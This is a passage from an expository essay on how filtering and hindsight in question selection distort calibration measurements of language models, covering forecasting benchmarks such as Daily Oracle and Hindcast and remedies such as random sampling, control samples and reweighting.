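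Paleka and colleagues compare writing questions after the event to a visitor from 2035 asking whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be "yes", because a "no" could not be known until 2040.

The same thing happens whenever one answer can be confirmed earlier than the other and the researcher keeps only resolved questions. Suppose there are 1,000 questions from 2023, each about whether some event will happen before 2036. A calibrated forecaster gives each event a 30% chance, and 300 eventually happen, 40 of them in the first year. A researcher who collects the resolved questions after that year gets only those 40, all with the answer "yes". The forecaster's probabilities look 70 points too low, although they were right for the full set.

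Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in two published datasets. Danny Halawi and others compiled the first from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. At least 3.8% of its questions needed no forecasting, including one that asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In the second dataset, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024.

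These shares limit the damage to a calibration score. If 3.8% of the questions are giveaways and a forecaster is calibrated on the rest, the giveaways can add at most 3.8 points of overconfidence, even if the forecaster is certain and wrong on every one. With 10%, the limit is 10 points. Both figures are minimums, so the true shares could be higher. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only questions whose answers they could have confirmed by the time of the test, whichever answer turned out to be correct.

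### How Daily Oracle writes its questions

Generating questions from later news creates a larger problem. The best-known example is Daily Oracle, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues. For each day from January 2020 to December 2024, they took six articles from American news outlets, three at random and three on the day's most reported stories. A language model summarised each article and picked out one new event. A second model then wrote two yes-or-no questions and two multiple-choice questions with three invented wrong options each, all phrased as if the outcome were still unknown. The answer to the first yes-or-no question had to be "yes" and the answer to the second had to be "no".

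Finally, a model gave each question up to two points on each of seven criteria, such as a correct answer and a clear date. Questions needed 13 of the 14 points, so a zero on any criterion ruled them out. The criterion that the answer must not be too obvious may favour surprising outcomes, although the example in the instructions is an answer that repeats the question. The process produced 16,783 yes-or-no questions and 14,727 multiple-choice questions.

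One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street, Detroit, in early November 2024. The answer is yes. Before the event, nobody would have had a reason to ask about that street, and a sensible forecaster would have put the chance close to zero. Another question was whether an apple juice recall would grow to 133,500 cases.

Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call this judgement inherently subjective. Dai and colleagues tried to prevent such questions by including examples of overly specific ones to avoid in their instructions. They also acknowledge that a system that starts from news articles will miss events that never happen, because those events don't appear in the news.

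### Too many surprises

Suppose there are 10,000 possible incidents like the one in Detroit, each with a 1% chance of happening. A calibrated forecaster is 99% sure that each one won't happen. 100 of them do. News outlets report all 100, and a question writer turns each report into a question with the answer "yes". The writer also adds questions about 100 of the 9,900 incidents that didn't happen. On these 200 questions, the forecaster is still 99% sure of "no" but is right only half the time. The overconfidence score is 49 points, and the selection ratio is 99.

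Most questions are less extreme than this. The system that Bosse and colleagues built also started mainly from news articles, but it wrote its questions before the outcomes were known, and 29% resolved "yes". Daily Oracle's target is about half "yes". If a forecaster is calibrated on questions with a 29% "yes" share, and only that share changes, to 50%, then events they give a 20% chance will happen 38% of the time. They will look 18 points too confident that those events won't happen. When they favour "yes", they will look underconfident instead.

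### Clues in the wording

The wording of a question can also reveal what the writer knew. One Daily Oracle question is whether the key prosecution witness in a 2024 trial in New York will be "someone other than Michael Cohen". The phrase suggests that the witness was Cohen, and the correct answer is "no".

Clues like this can make a calibrated forecaster look underconfident. Suppose a model is 60% confident in its answers to 100 questions and, without clues, would get 60 right. Now suppose half the questions contain a clue that leads it to the right answer without raising its confidence. It gets all 50 of those right and 30 of the others, or 80 in total, so it looks underconfident by 20 points. If the clues also raise its confidence to 100% on those 50 questions, it is calibrated again, but its answers to them don't show how well it forecasts.

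The Detroit question could mislead a forecaster in either direction. Someone who takes it at face value says "no" with near certainty and is wrong, but someone who wonders why anyone would name that particular block says "yes".

To find out how far clues alone can take a forecaster, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions from each dataset and tested it on later ones. It had no news articles to consult and was too old to know the outcomes:

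| Questions | Accuracy from guessing | DeBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, yes-or-no | 50% | over 80% |
| Daily Oracle, four options | 25% | up to 80% |
| Four options, written by the same method with a newer model and better instructions | 25% | 55% |
| Manifold | 50% | 59% |
| Metaculus | 50% | 55% |

The questions people wrote before the event revealed much less about their answers than those models wrote afterwards. A newer model and better instructions helped, but DeBERTa's accuracy was still more than twice chance.

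Large models that had not trained on Daily Oracle did worse than DeBERTa. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the best such model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 64% on yes-or-no questions from 2024 and 62% on multiple-choice questions. The comparison is rough because the two tests may cover different months, but it suggests that a model has to see many such questions before it can fully exploit the clues. For models that haven't, the surplus of surprising events may matter more. Dai and colleagues measured accuracy and not calibration, so their results can't show whether it does.

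### Outcomes that drop out of the news

Later news can leave out surprising outcomes as well as overrepresent them. Paleka and colleagues describe a company that closes in early 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the answer would have been zero. But reporters write little about a company after it closes, so a system that generates questions from later articles is unlikely to ask that question. This is survivorship bias, which also affects studies of investment funds that leave out the funds that failed.

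Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 companies a 10% chance of closing, and ten close. If the test covers only the revenue of the 90 survivors, it leaves out all ten closures, and the forecaster looks 10 points too pessimistic. If someone instead read a report that one of the ten had closed and wrote a question about whether it would close, that question would make the forecaster look too optimistic.

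Open-ended questions can hide outcomes in a similar way. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 330 questions that a model had written from Al Jazeera articles about early 2026. One asked who would be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. The article named Balendra Shah, so someone had taken office. DeepSeek V4 Pro often gave answers such as "no new appointment", which lowered its score, although that answer might have been sensible before the event.

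Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a favourite a 50% chance of taking office by a given date, other candidates 20% in total, and a 30% chance that nobody does. If every question comes from an article about an actual appointment, the favourite takes office in 50 of every 70 cases, or 71%. The forecaster then looks underconfident about the favourite by 21 points, because the test excludes every case in which nobody took office.

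Goel and colleagues also used models to remove questions that could be answered confidently from articles published before June 2025, six months before the simulation began. This removes stale questions, but also discards correct forecasts that a model made early and with confidence. They then removed questions that models failed even with full access to the web in April 2026, because the answer keys might be wrong. On 229 of the 330 remaining questions, none of the four best agents ended with the right answer as its first choice.

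The best agent, GPT-5.5, was right about 25% of the time. It gave at least 50% probability to 27% of its wrong answers, which Goel and colleagues take as a sign of significant overconfidence. These figures don't show whether it was overconfident, because even a calibrated forecaster gets some answers wrong at that level. GPT-5.5 had about 82 right answers, and about 68 wrong answers that it gave at least 50%. If it gave all of its right answers at least 50% too, it was right on 55% of its answers in that range, which could be close to its stated confidence.

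### Adding questions with the opposite answer

A common remedy is to alter each question slightly so that the answer flips, which stops a forecaster from scoring well by always saying "yes". Daily Oracle pairs "yes" and "no" questions in this way, and Paleka and others used a similar method in an earlier dataset.

However, the altered questions are just as specific as the originals. Suppose the Detroit question had a twin about the next block, where nobody found a body. A calibrated forecaster would be almost certain of "no" on both and right about only one. The pair has one "yes" and one "no", but the forecaster would still appear overconfident by nearly 50 points. Removing that error would take thousands of questions about blocks where nothing happened.

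Altering a question can also leave traces, such as the phrase "someone other than Michael Cohen". Paleka and colleagues balanced the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers before training DeBERTa, so its accuracy of over 80% can't come from an excess of "yes" answers.

The altered questions also stay close to what the news reported, so plans that quietly come to nothing are still missing.

### Hindcast and other tests from 2026

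*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, July 2026) used questions from Polymarket, which people had written before the outcomes were known, so hindsight could not affect the wording. Models could search a fixed archive of Reddit posts, and the search tool returned only posts from before a chosen date, which kept later information out. However, the researchers still chose among the questions after the outcomes were known.

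The researchers began with 3,427 markets that had resolved "yes" or "no", of which 83% were "no". An AI judge that had been given each outcome searched the archive for evidence. It gave its top mark to posts with explicit evidence for the correct answer. The researchers kept only markets with a "strong" rating, then balanced the answers, which left 106 "yes" and 110 "no".

These two steps can distort calibration in opposite directions. Keeping only markets where the evidence pointed the right way removes the cases in which it misled people. Suppose the evidence is right in 80 of 100 markets and a forecaster follows it with 80% confidence. If the filter drops the other 20, the forecaster is right in every remaining market and looks underconfident by 20 percentage points.

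Balancing the "yes" and "no" answers makes the forecaster look too sure that nothing will happen. The share of "yes" answers rose from 17% in the original markets to 49% in the final set. If markets had been kept or dropped based only on their outcome, a forecaster who was calibrated on the original markets and 90% sure of "no" would be right 65% of the time on the final set.

The balance also changes what counts as a good score. Qwen3-32B, the best of the nine models with access to the archive, had a Brier score of 0.179, which beats the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But on the original markets, someone who knew only the share of "yes" answers could have scored 0.14 by always saying 17%.

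The overall balance does not hold within every topic. Nearly all the entertainment questions asked whether a particular song would be number one that week, and nearly all resolved "no". Without the archive, models usually got these right by staying near the base rate. With it, they found excited posts from fans and switched to "yes". This looks like real overconfidence, since fans will be just as excited about next month's songs.

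Wang and colleagues (October 2026) try to keep hindsight out of the questions they write. For regular announcements, a fixed rule sets the threshold from figures published before the forecast date. For Britain, the question was whether growth would exceed the 0.6% first reported for the previous quarter, so nobody could have chosen that number to make the result surprising. For one-off events, an AI agent searches older news and calendars for matters that were still pending, which can find plans that were never carried out. Even so, some of the 287 questions in the first release were written with the outcomes visible.

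### Training forecasters on questions from the news

Developers also use these questions to train models, which can then learn the flaws. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, had a model write about 745,000 open-ended questions from 248,000 articles. Other models checked them and chose the best question from each article. The instructions were not to reveal the answer, yet over 40% of the chosen questions contained it word for word. A model rewrote or rejected most of these, and a text search removed the rest. After further filtering, about 52,000 questions remained.

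When the researchers trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. After they removed the leaked answers, training improved its forecasts. But a text search finds only the answer's exact words, so subtler clues may have remained.

The answers came word for word from the articles and were usually names or places. A model trained on them has little chance to learn that an expected event, such as an appointment, sometimes doesn't happen. Training on the open-ended questions alone didn't improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which may be due to the difference in format as well as the difference in content. Chandak and colleagues therefore added 2,000 resolved Metaculus questions to the final training set.

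The final model was better calibrated on news questions from outlets it hadn't trained on, and on three general tests unrelated to forecasting. So it had learned more than the habits of the newspapers it trained on. But one of these tests, SimpleQA, is so hard that a model can improve its calibration there just by becoming less confident. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that relying on news skews their questions. They also note that newspapers report some events, such as scientific breakthroughs, after a delay, which makes them easier to "predict".

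## Should a well-calibrated answerer expect trick questions?

Quiz writers like surprising answers, and most people who take quizzes know it. One could therefore argue that the way questions are selected doesn't excuse a bad calibration score. Someone who can tell that a question comes from a hard exam should lower their confidence, and if they don't, they really are miscalibrated. The claim that models should have reported low confidence on Humanity's Last Exam relies on this argument.

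The question also came up in a forum debate about calibration quizzes. One commenter complained about a study that asked people for a range they were 90% sure contained the number of IBM's employees. Fewer than 90% of the ranges did, and the researchers blamed overconfidence. But IBM was an unusually large company, with almost 400,000 employees, more than four times as many as Microsoft. Another commenter answered that people should allow for the chance of a trick question, and that those who underestimated that chance were overconfident.

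The reply was that this instead tests people's guess about how tricky the author is. That single guess affects every answer in the quiz.

### One guess behind every answer

In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) describes an urn that holds 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. Before the draw, the right confidence that any particular toss will land heads is 60%. But all ten tosses will land the same way, so either all of these forecasts come true or none do. More tosses wouldn't change this, because they all depend on the same draw.

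A quiz by an unknown author works in much the same way. Suppose an answerer has a cue that is right 80% of the time on randomly drawn questions, and thinks the author is equally likely to have drawn the questions at random or picked them with a selection ratio of 4. With a selection ratio of 4, the cue is right only half the time. The answerer should therefore report 65% confidence, halfway between 80% and 50%.

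In general, let $p$ be the answerer's confidence before allowing for selection, and let $\pi(k)$ be the probability they give to each selection ratio $k$. Then:

$$\text{confidence to state} = \sum_k \pi(k)\,\frac{p}{p + k(1-p)}$$

The table shows the overconfidence scores for three possible answers:

| Stated confidence | Random quiz | Tricky quiz | Many quizzes, half of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
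| 80% | 0 | +30 | +15 |
| 65% | −15 | +15 | 0 |
| 50% | −30 | 0 | −15 |

The answerer who says 65% is doing the best they can, but they look miscalibrated by 15 points on either quiz, however many questions it has. Taking quizzes by many authors would remove the error if half of those quizzes were tricky. If only one in ten is tricky, the cue is right 77% of the time, and the answerer looks underconfident by 12 points no matter how many quizzes they take. Their score then reflects a mistaken belief about quiz authors, and that belief matters little to anyone who wants to rely on their confidence outside quizzes.

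With stronger selection, the answerer should change their answers. At a ratio of 9, the cue is right only 31% of the time, so on a question with two options the answerer should pick the option the cue doesn't favor, with 69% confidence. An author who expects answerers to switch can go back to ordinary questions.

This reply doesn't excuse every high score. Someone who sees a 10% chance of getting every question on an exam wrong can't reasonably average more than 90% confidence in their answers. OpenAI's o1 averaged 93% confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, which leaves at most a 7% chance of getting every question wrong. That seems too low for questions so visibly obscure.

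### How feedback would settle the matter

Answerers can work out what kind of quiz they are taking if they learn the result after each question. In the example, a right answer multiplies the odds that the quiz is tricky by 50/80, or 0.625, and a wrong answer multiplies them by 50/20, or 2.5:

| Results so far | Chance that the quiz is tricky | Confidence to state next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 65% |
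| 8 of 10 right | 13% | 76% |
| 7 of 10 right | 37% | 69% |
| 5 of 10 right | 90% | 53% |
| 16 of 20 right | 2% | 79% |
| 10 of 20 right | 99% | 50% |

Twenty questions are usually enough. Without feedback, the answerer should still say 65% on the thousandth question.

In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) review when coherent people, whose probabilities are consistent with one another, expect to be calibrated. They always do if they learn every earlier outcome before giving their next probability. Without feedback, they expect it on a set of interchangeable questions only if they regard the questions as independent. Someone who is unsure whether the author wrote tricky questions can't regard them as independent, because one wrong answer makes a tricky quiz more likely. In the example, a wrong answer lowers the right confidence for the next question from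 65% to 59%.

Questions on unrelated subjects are also linked because the same person answers them all. Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, argues that people who are unsure of their own calibration will never see two events as independent. If someone's estimates of the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury both turn out too low, they have some reason to raise their estimate of a country's population.

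### What people do with warnings and feedback

Knowing that a quiz contains trick questions is much less useful than knowing which ones they are. In *Can People Identify “Deceptive” or “Misleading” Items* (2017), Koriat showed 20 students 80 pairs of lines or shapes. In earlier research, most people had misjudged which was longer or larger in 23 of these pairs. He warned the students that some pairs mislead most people and asked them to say which. They called 53% of the misleading pairs deceptive, but also 51% of the others. They also overestimated the number of tricks, since only 29% of the pairs were misleading.

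People did no better when Koriat told them that exactly half the pairs were misleading, or when he used general-knowledge questions, unless he told them the right answers. They did seem able to spot problems where quick intuition leads to the wrong answer and careful reasoning to the right one. For other kinds of misleading question, a warning can justify only lowering confidence by the same amount on every question in the test. That may correct average confidence, but people will still be as confident where their cues mislead them as where the cues work.

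Feedback has had mixed results. In *Overconfidence: Feedback and Item Difficulty Effects*, Pulford and Colman (1997) gave 150 students 20 questions from the board game Trivial Pursuit. The questions were all hard, all medium or all easy, based on how many people had answered them correctly in a pilot study. Telling half the students the correct answer after each question had no significant effect on their overconfidence. Students still noticed much of the difference in difficulty. They were 29% confident on hard questions and got 21% right, and were 68% confident on easy ones and got 79% right. They had to supply the answers themselves, and people can often tell when they don't know a fact, such as the flavour of Grand Marnier, whereas they had no such sign with Koriat's misleading pairs.

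Pulford and Colman also describe a 1987 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, in which people practised on questions that were harder than they looked. After learning how badly they had done, they overcompensated and became underconfident. Sieck and colleagues see this as some support for the idea that people start a test with expectations about how tricky it will be.

Longer training may also teach people mainly about one kind of test. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave 12 acquaintances detailed feedback after each session of 200 general-knowledge questions. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and that it did not carry over to tasks with different content. Both results would follow if people had learned to subtract a fixed amount from their confidence on one kind of question, though other explanations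 are possible.

### Calibrated on which questions?

A forecaster or a model can be calibrated on one set of questions and not on another. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town and a forecaster says 30% every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated over all days. But if it rains on 60% of the days that follow a rainy day, the forecasts for those days are 30 points too low.

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proves that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must expect to be well calibrated in the long run. This holds for any infinite series of days chosen using only what the forecaster knew beforehand, such as all days after rain. Dawid notes that the result fails if the choice can depend on the outcome, because someone could then pick only dry days.

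An author who picks questions for their surprising answers breaks this condition. But an answerer who knows the author does this can treat the fact that a question was asked as evidence about its answer. The relevant class is then all of this author's questions, and the theorem applies again if the answerer gets feedback. How much an answerer should adjust for selection therefore depends on what they know about how the questions were chosen.

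Expecting to be calibrated doesn't guarantee that you will be, though. In a published comment on Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane notes that someone can be coherent and also certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, shows that for any forecasting method, one can describe weather that would make it miscalibrated. For example, it might rain 80% of the time when the forecast is 30%, and 20% of the time when the forecast is 80%. Similarly, a question author who knows how an answerer allows for tricks could write questions that make the answerer miscalibrated, so no allowance works against every author.

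Dorst argues that poor calibration is weak evidence of bad reasoning when the tester knows something about the questions that the answerer doesn't. Suppose Calvin gives 50 answers at 80% confidence and 35 are right. Before seeing the results, a tester considers every whole percentage from 60% to 99% equally likely to be the average confidence that Calvin's evidence justified. The tester therefore starts with a 37.5% chance that it was below 75%, which would make Calvin substantially overconfident. Learning that 35 answers were right raises that chance to 78%. But if the tester also knows that the quiz is tricky enough to lower Calvin's expected accuracy by 10 points, the same result lowers the chance from 37.5% to 22%.

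Even random questions can share a hidden difficulty. Dorst asked 200 Americans to compare randomly drawn pairs from the 20 largest US cities. They were 80% confident and 68% right, so random sampling did not remove their overconfidence, though it nearly did with German cities. Dorst suggests that what people know about a subject can be misleading as a whole, so that their errors are correlated. A simulation based on this idea fitted the results well, but he thought of applying the idea only after seeing them.

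### Models that learn to expect exams

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes an experiment that resembles the quiz with feedback. The researchers offered language models nine coding tasks in a row, and a model could accept or decline each one. For each task it accepted, a model earned a dollar if it succeeded, lost a dollar if it failed, and learned the result. The researchers selected on the answer, picking the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one.

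By the ninth task, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%. The quiz-taker in the earlier example would have dropped to 54% after getting four of eight answers wrong. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident and earned more, mostly by declining more tasks rather than by getting better at predicting which ones they could do. The researchers turned off extended reasoning so that models couldn't solve a task before stating their confidence. The newest models they tested date from 2025.

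Without feedback, a model can rely only on how the questions look. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) cites earlier work in which models' stated confidence stayed in a narrow, high range however difficult the questions were, and its own results fit that pattern. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, reports better results. Models reported more uncertainty on questions they considered difficult, and were right over 90% of the time when they reported little uncertainty. Because the exams were written to test students, these results show that models can respond to visible difficulty, but not that they can adjust for questions being selected because models get them wrong.

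Developers could train a model to make that allowance. Suppose it learns to say 50% on exam-like questions where it would otherwise say 80%. It would be perfectly calibrated on an exam with a selection ratio of 4. But if a user asks similar questions that nobody selected, the model is right 80% of the time and looks underconfident by 30 points.

Training data can have this effect even if nobody intends it. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how likely a model's answer is to be right. Its developers needed enough wrong answers to train it, so they favoured benchmarks on which strong models score 20% to 80%. Suppose such a tool is calibrated on questions that models get right half the time, then used on questions they get right 90% of the time. If it can't detect that the new questions are easier, answers it rates at 50% will be right 90% of the time. In practice, the tool receives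 each question as input and may identify many of the easy ones.

Users' questions aren't a random sample either, because people often ask what they couldn't answer themselves. Suppose 1,000 questions come up in someone's work, and a model would answer each with 80% confidence and get 800 right. The person can answer 600 alone and asks the model the other 400. If the model's errors are unrelated to what the person knows, it gets 320 of the 400 right, or 80%. If 160 of its 200 errors are among those 400, it gets only 240 right, or 60%, and it would be correct to lower its confidence somewhat to allow for difficulty.

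Some people ask a model things they could easily do themselves, to save time, while others ask because they can't find the answer on their own. How much a model should allow for trick questions therefore differs between users, even when their questions look the same. A model could in principle learn the right allowance from a user's corrections, as a quiz-taker learns from each result, but people who had to ask often can't tell when the answer is wrong.

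## How can a calibration test be built or corrected to avoid the bias?

Drawing questions at random from a population defined in advance prevents the bias. Testers who need harder questions, or who already have a filtered set, can use weaker remedies, most of which work only if someone recorded how the questions were chosen.

### Drawing questions at random

The tester first defines the set of eligible questions, such as every question users sent to a company's chatbot in March, and then picks some at random. Random selection prevents anyone from favouring questions with surprising answers, and the result holds for the rest of March's questions within a margin of error. It may not hold for April's if users' interests change.

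The main difficulty is finding the answers. Exam writers usually know the answer before they write the question, but users' questions come without answers, so experts have to work them out. Experts won't be able to answer some of them, and if the tester drops those, the remaining set will over-represent questions whose answers are easy to find. It is better to report how many questions went unanswered and how confident the model was on them.

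A calibration curve also requires many answers. With 400 answers at 80% confidence, the margin of error on the share correct is about 4 percentage points. If a model reports 80% on only one question in twenty, the tester needs 8,000 random questions to collect that many. The tester can record the model's confidence on all 8,000 without an answer key, and then have experts answer only up to 400 from each confidence level. Choosing questions by confidence doesn't bias the curve. To get the overconfidence score, the tester weights each level by its share of the 8,000.

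Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling or stratified sampling (random sampling within groups, such as subjects). They add that a small, well-designed set can be a better measure than a large one. Only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Recording the filter and keeping a control sample

Builders who want to filter questions can still record what the filter did and set aside some questions before filtering. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) kept an unusually full record for *M-GATE*, a benchmark that tests whether models can spot grammatical errors in 30 languages. Linguists wrote correct and incorrect sentences and tried each on five models. A sentence qualified if at least two models misjudged it. Other linguists reviewed the sentences, and the researchers then picked the hardest 100 in each language.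 They report the share of reviewed sentences they picked, broken down by how many of the five models had misjudged each one.

Even this record omits the sentences that the linguists never submitted, and nobody counted those. The linguists were paid only for sentences that qualified, so they had little reason to submit the ones that models judged correctly.

Burkert and colleagues also tested some models on 541 reviewed sentences they had left out of the benchmark. Each model's score was the correlation between its judgments and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.36 on the benchmark and 0.94 on the other sentences, and GPT-5.4 scored −0.16 and 0.68. Much of the benchmark's difficulty therefore comes from how its sentences were selected.

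These 541 sentences would make a poor control sample for calibration, because the researchers used only sentences that had tricked at most one of the five models. This selection favours the models, so a calibrated model would probably look underconfident on them. A proper control sample is a random draw from all the sentences the researchers tried, regardless of how the filter sorted them.

Such a sample can be small. For Humanity's Last Exam, a random sample of 500 of the 70,000 attempts would have been enough to estimate each model's accuracy before filtering to within about 4 percentage points. That would have settled most of the doubt about how overconfident o1 was on those attempts. Experts would have had to review the 500 questions, most of which would never have appeared in the exam.

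### Filtering with models that nobody will test

If builders filter questions with one set of models and test a different set, they don't directly remove the questions that a tested model gets right. Burkert and colleagues partly did this by keeping flagship models out of their panel of five, because they didn't want a benchmark built around the strongest models' particular weaknesses.

They then checked how far related models shared the panel's errors. For each of the five companies, they re-scored every model on the sentences that would have qualified without that company's model. Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to everyone else's, DeepSeek's and xAI's each gained 0.07, Google's gained 0.02, and OpenAI's lost 0.01. The xAI result is the strongest evidence because the panel's xAI model, Grok 4.1 Fast, is not in the published results, yet its relatives Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 still scored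 lower because of it. It is therefore safer to leave out the filter model's whole family.

A filter model that shares few errors with the tested model does little to make the test hard for it. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a bank of legal multiple-choice questions whose builders used Claude Haiku 4.5 to remove questions that a model could answer from the options alone. With the question hidden, Haiku answered 20% of the remaining 8,128 questions correctly, which is below chance, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 32% correctly and GPT-5.6 answered 52%. A filter like this probably does little to distort GPT-5.6's calibration, but it leaves many questions that GPT-5.6 can answer from the options alone.

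Builders can't assume that models from different companies fail independently. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models are, the more often they pick the same wrong option when both fail, even if their designs differ. The overlap also depends on the subject. Chen found maths problems that every model got wrong, but for each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of the 52 models that had answered it was right. To know how much a filter has distorted a new model's results, builders have to run that model on some of the rejected questions, so they again need a control sample.

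### Reweighting the answers that survive

A tester who knows what share of right and wrong answers the filter kept can correct for it by reweighting the answers that remain. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence and 800 are right. If the filter keeps all the wrong answers but only a quarter of the right ones, 200 of each remain and the model looks only 50% accurate. Counting each remaining right answer four times restores the original 800 right and 200 wrong, or 80% accuracy.

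In general, let $s_i$ be the chance that question $i$ enters the test, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the answers at one confidence level:

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i y_i/s_i}{\sum_i 1/s_i}$$

King and Zeng recommend corrections of the same kind for studies of wars and other rare events. The rates that Burkert and colleagues published would give these weights:

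| Models tricked, out of five | Share of sentences selected | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 11 |
| One | 33% | 3.0 |
| Two | 62% | 1.6 |
| Three | 81% | 1.2 |
| Four or five | 95% | 1.1 |

These weights depend on what the five panel models did, so a tester could use them for any other model. The tester could recover results only for the sentences that the linguists submitted and reviewers approved, and only roughly, because the researchers also considered sentence length and used two more models to break ties.

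Reweighting fails when a benchmark keeps only the questions that a model got wrong. In that case, $s_i$ is zero for every question the model got right, so none of those questions remain to be weighted. The model may get a few of the kept questions right on a second attempt, but the questions it always gets right are missing, and reweighting can't account for them.

The correction also fails if the tester has to guess the rates, because the corrected accuracy then depends more on the guess than on the model. In the example, a tester who thinks the filter kept half of the right answers will count each one twice and get 67%. One who thinks it kept an eighth will get 89%.

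Even with known rates, a harsh filter leaves too few right answers for a reliable correction. If it keeps one right answer in a hundred, about eight of 800 remain, each with a weight of 100. By chance there could easily be five or eleven, and the corrected accuracy would then be 71% or 85% instead of 80%.

### Giving people the same questions

A human baseline can show whether the questions mislead people as well as models, though it doesn't correct the calibration curve. The best-developed example is *GRACE*, which has 243 trivia questions. Each question gives at least five sentences of clues to a single answer, and the clues get easier as they go. A moderator reads them aloud to two teams, and either team can buzz in at any time. A team that buzzes early needs fewer clues but risks being wrong, so good players buzz only when they are confident enough.

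The researchers held 93 matches with 17 human teams and three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral 7B. Human teams faced a model in 55 matches and each other in 38. The humans were generally less accurate than the models but better calibrated. GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed in with wrong answers far more often than people did. In a separate written test with 15 players, people who had the right answer were more than 50% likely to buzz at most points in a question, while the models stayed below 45%.

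However, the writers saw GPT-3.5's guess and its confidence after every sentence, and had to keep the guess wrong until at least the second-last sentence. Their instructions encouraged clues that drew confident wrong guesses. They also had to make sure that most people could answer by the end. This process therefore selected questions against models and in favour of people.

The models' buzzing rule made this worse. Each model buzzed once its confidence passed a threshold, which the researchers had set using records of people playing on older, ordinary questions. A threshold that suits ordinary questions is too low for questions written to draw confident mistakes, so a model could buzz too early in these matches even if its confidence was reliable on other trivia.

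CalScore, the measure that the researchers propose, has a separate flaw. It rewards a model for overstating its confidence whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong. The model's score rises by its stated confidence when it is right and falls by the same amount when it is wrong, and clues count for more if few people have answered yet. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it reports 60% confidence, it gains 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12 per clue on average, before the weighting for how many people have answered. If it reports 100%, it gains 0.2.

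A human baseline can help show whether a model's overconfidence comes from ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys or trick questions that fool everybody. If people are well calibrated on the same questions, those faults are unlikely to be the cause. But a baseline doesn't correct for choosing questions that models tend to get wrong. Suppose a person and a model are both right on 80% of the answers they give at 80% confidence, and their errors are unrelated. If a filter is four times as likely to keep a question the model got wrong as one it got right, the model's accuracy falls to 50% and the person's stays at 80%. The person then looks better calibrated by 30 points, although the two were equally well calibrated before the filtering.

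The models in *GRACE* are also old. Two of the 15 newer models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested had better Brier scores than their human tester, but the comparison included only one person and used questions meant to expose models' failures.

### Matching the spread of difficulty

Overconfidence usually grows with difficulty, so a test should have about the same mix of easy and hard questions as the work that people will use the model for. Sun and colleagues, in their paper on benchmarks and difficulty, offer a way to check this. They ran 12 models on most of the benchmarks and estimated each question's difficulty from how often the models succeeded and how capable those models were. If model $j$ has ability $\theta_j$ and question $i$ has difficulty $b_i$, then:

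$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

They then rescaled difficulty to run from 0 to 1 and calculated how far the questions would have to move along this scale, on average, to match a target. When the target was an even spread of difficulty, the distance ranged from 0.04 for a benchmark of coding agents to 0.18 for a set of school science questions. They prove that an even spread is the safest target if nobody knows at what difficulty two models differ. Testers who know what they want to use the model for should instead match the difficulty of that use.

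They also prove a limit on how much a benchmark's difficulty mix can distort the accuracy gap between two models. Suppose that gap changes by at most 5 points for every tenth of the difficulty scale. If the benchmark's mix is 0.1 away from the target mix, the measured gap is off by at most 5 points. A model that leads by more than 5 points on the target mix must therefore also lead on the benchmark.

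Matching question sets on difficulty doesn't remove the bias from selecting questions by their answers, because two questions can be equally hard for different reasons. Suppose a model gets half the questions right in each of two sets of 100. The first set is a random draw of visibly obscure questions, on which the model reports 50% confidence. The second set contains ordinary-looking questions, on which it reports 80% confidence, but a filter has kept too many of the ones it gets wrong. Although the sets are equally difficult, the model looks perfectly calibrated on the first and overconfident by 30 points on the second. A wrong answer key has the same effect, because a question looks very hard when every good model is marked wrong on it.

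### Rules for forecasting questions

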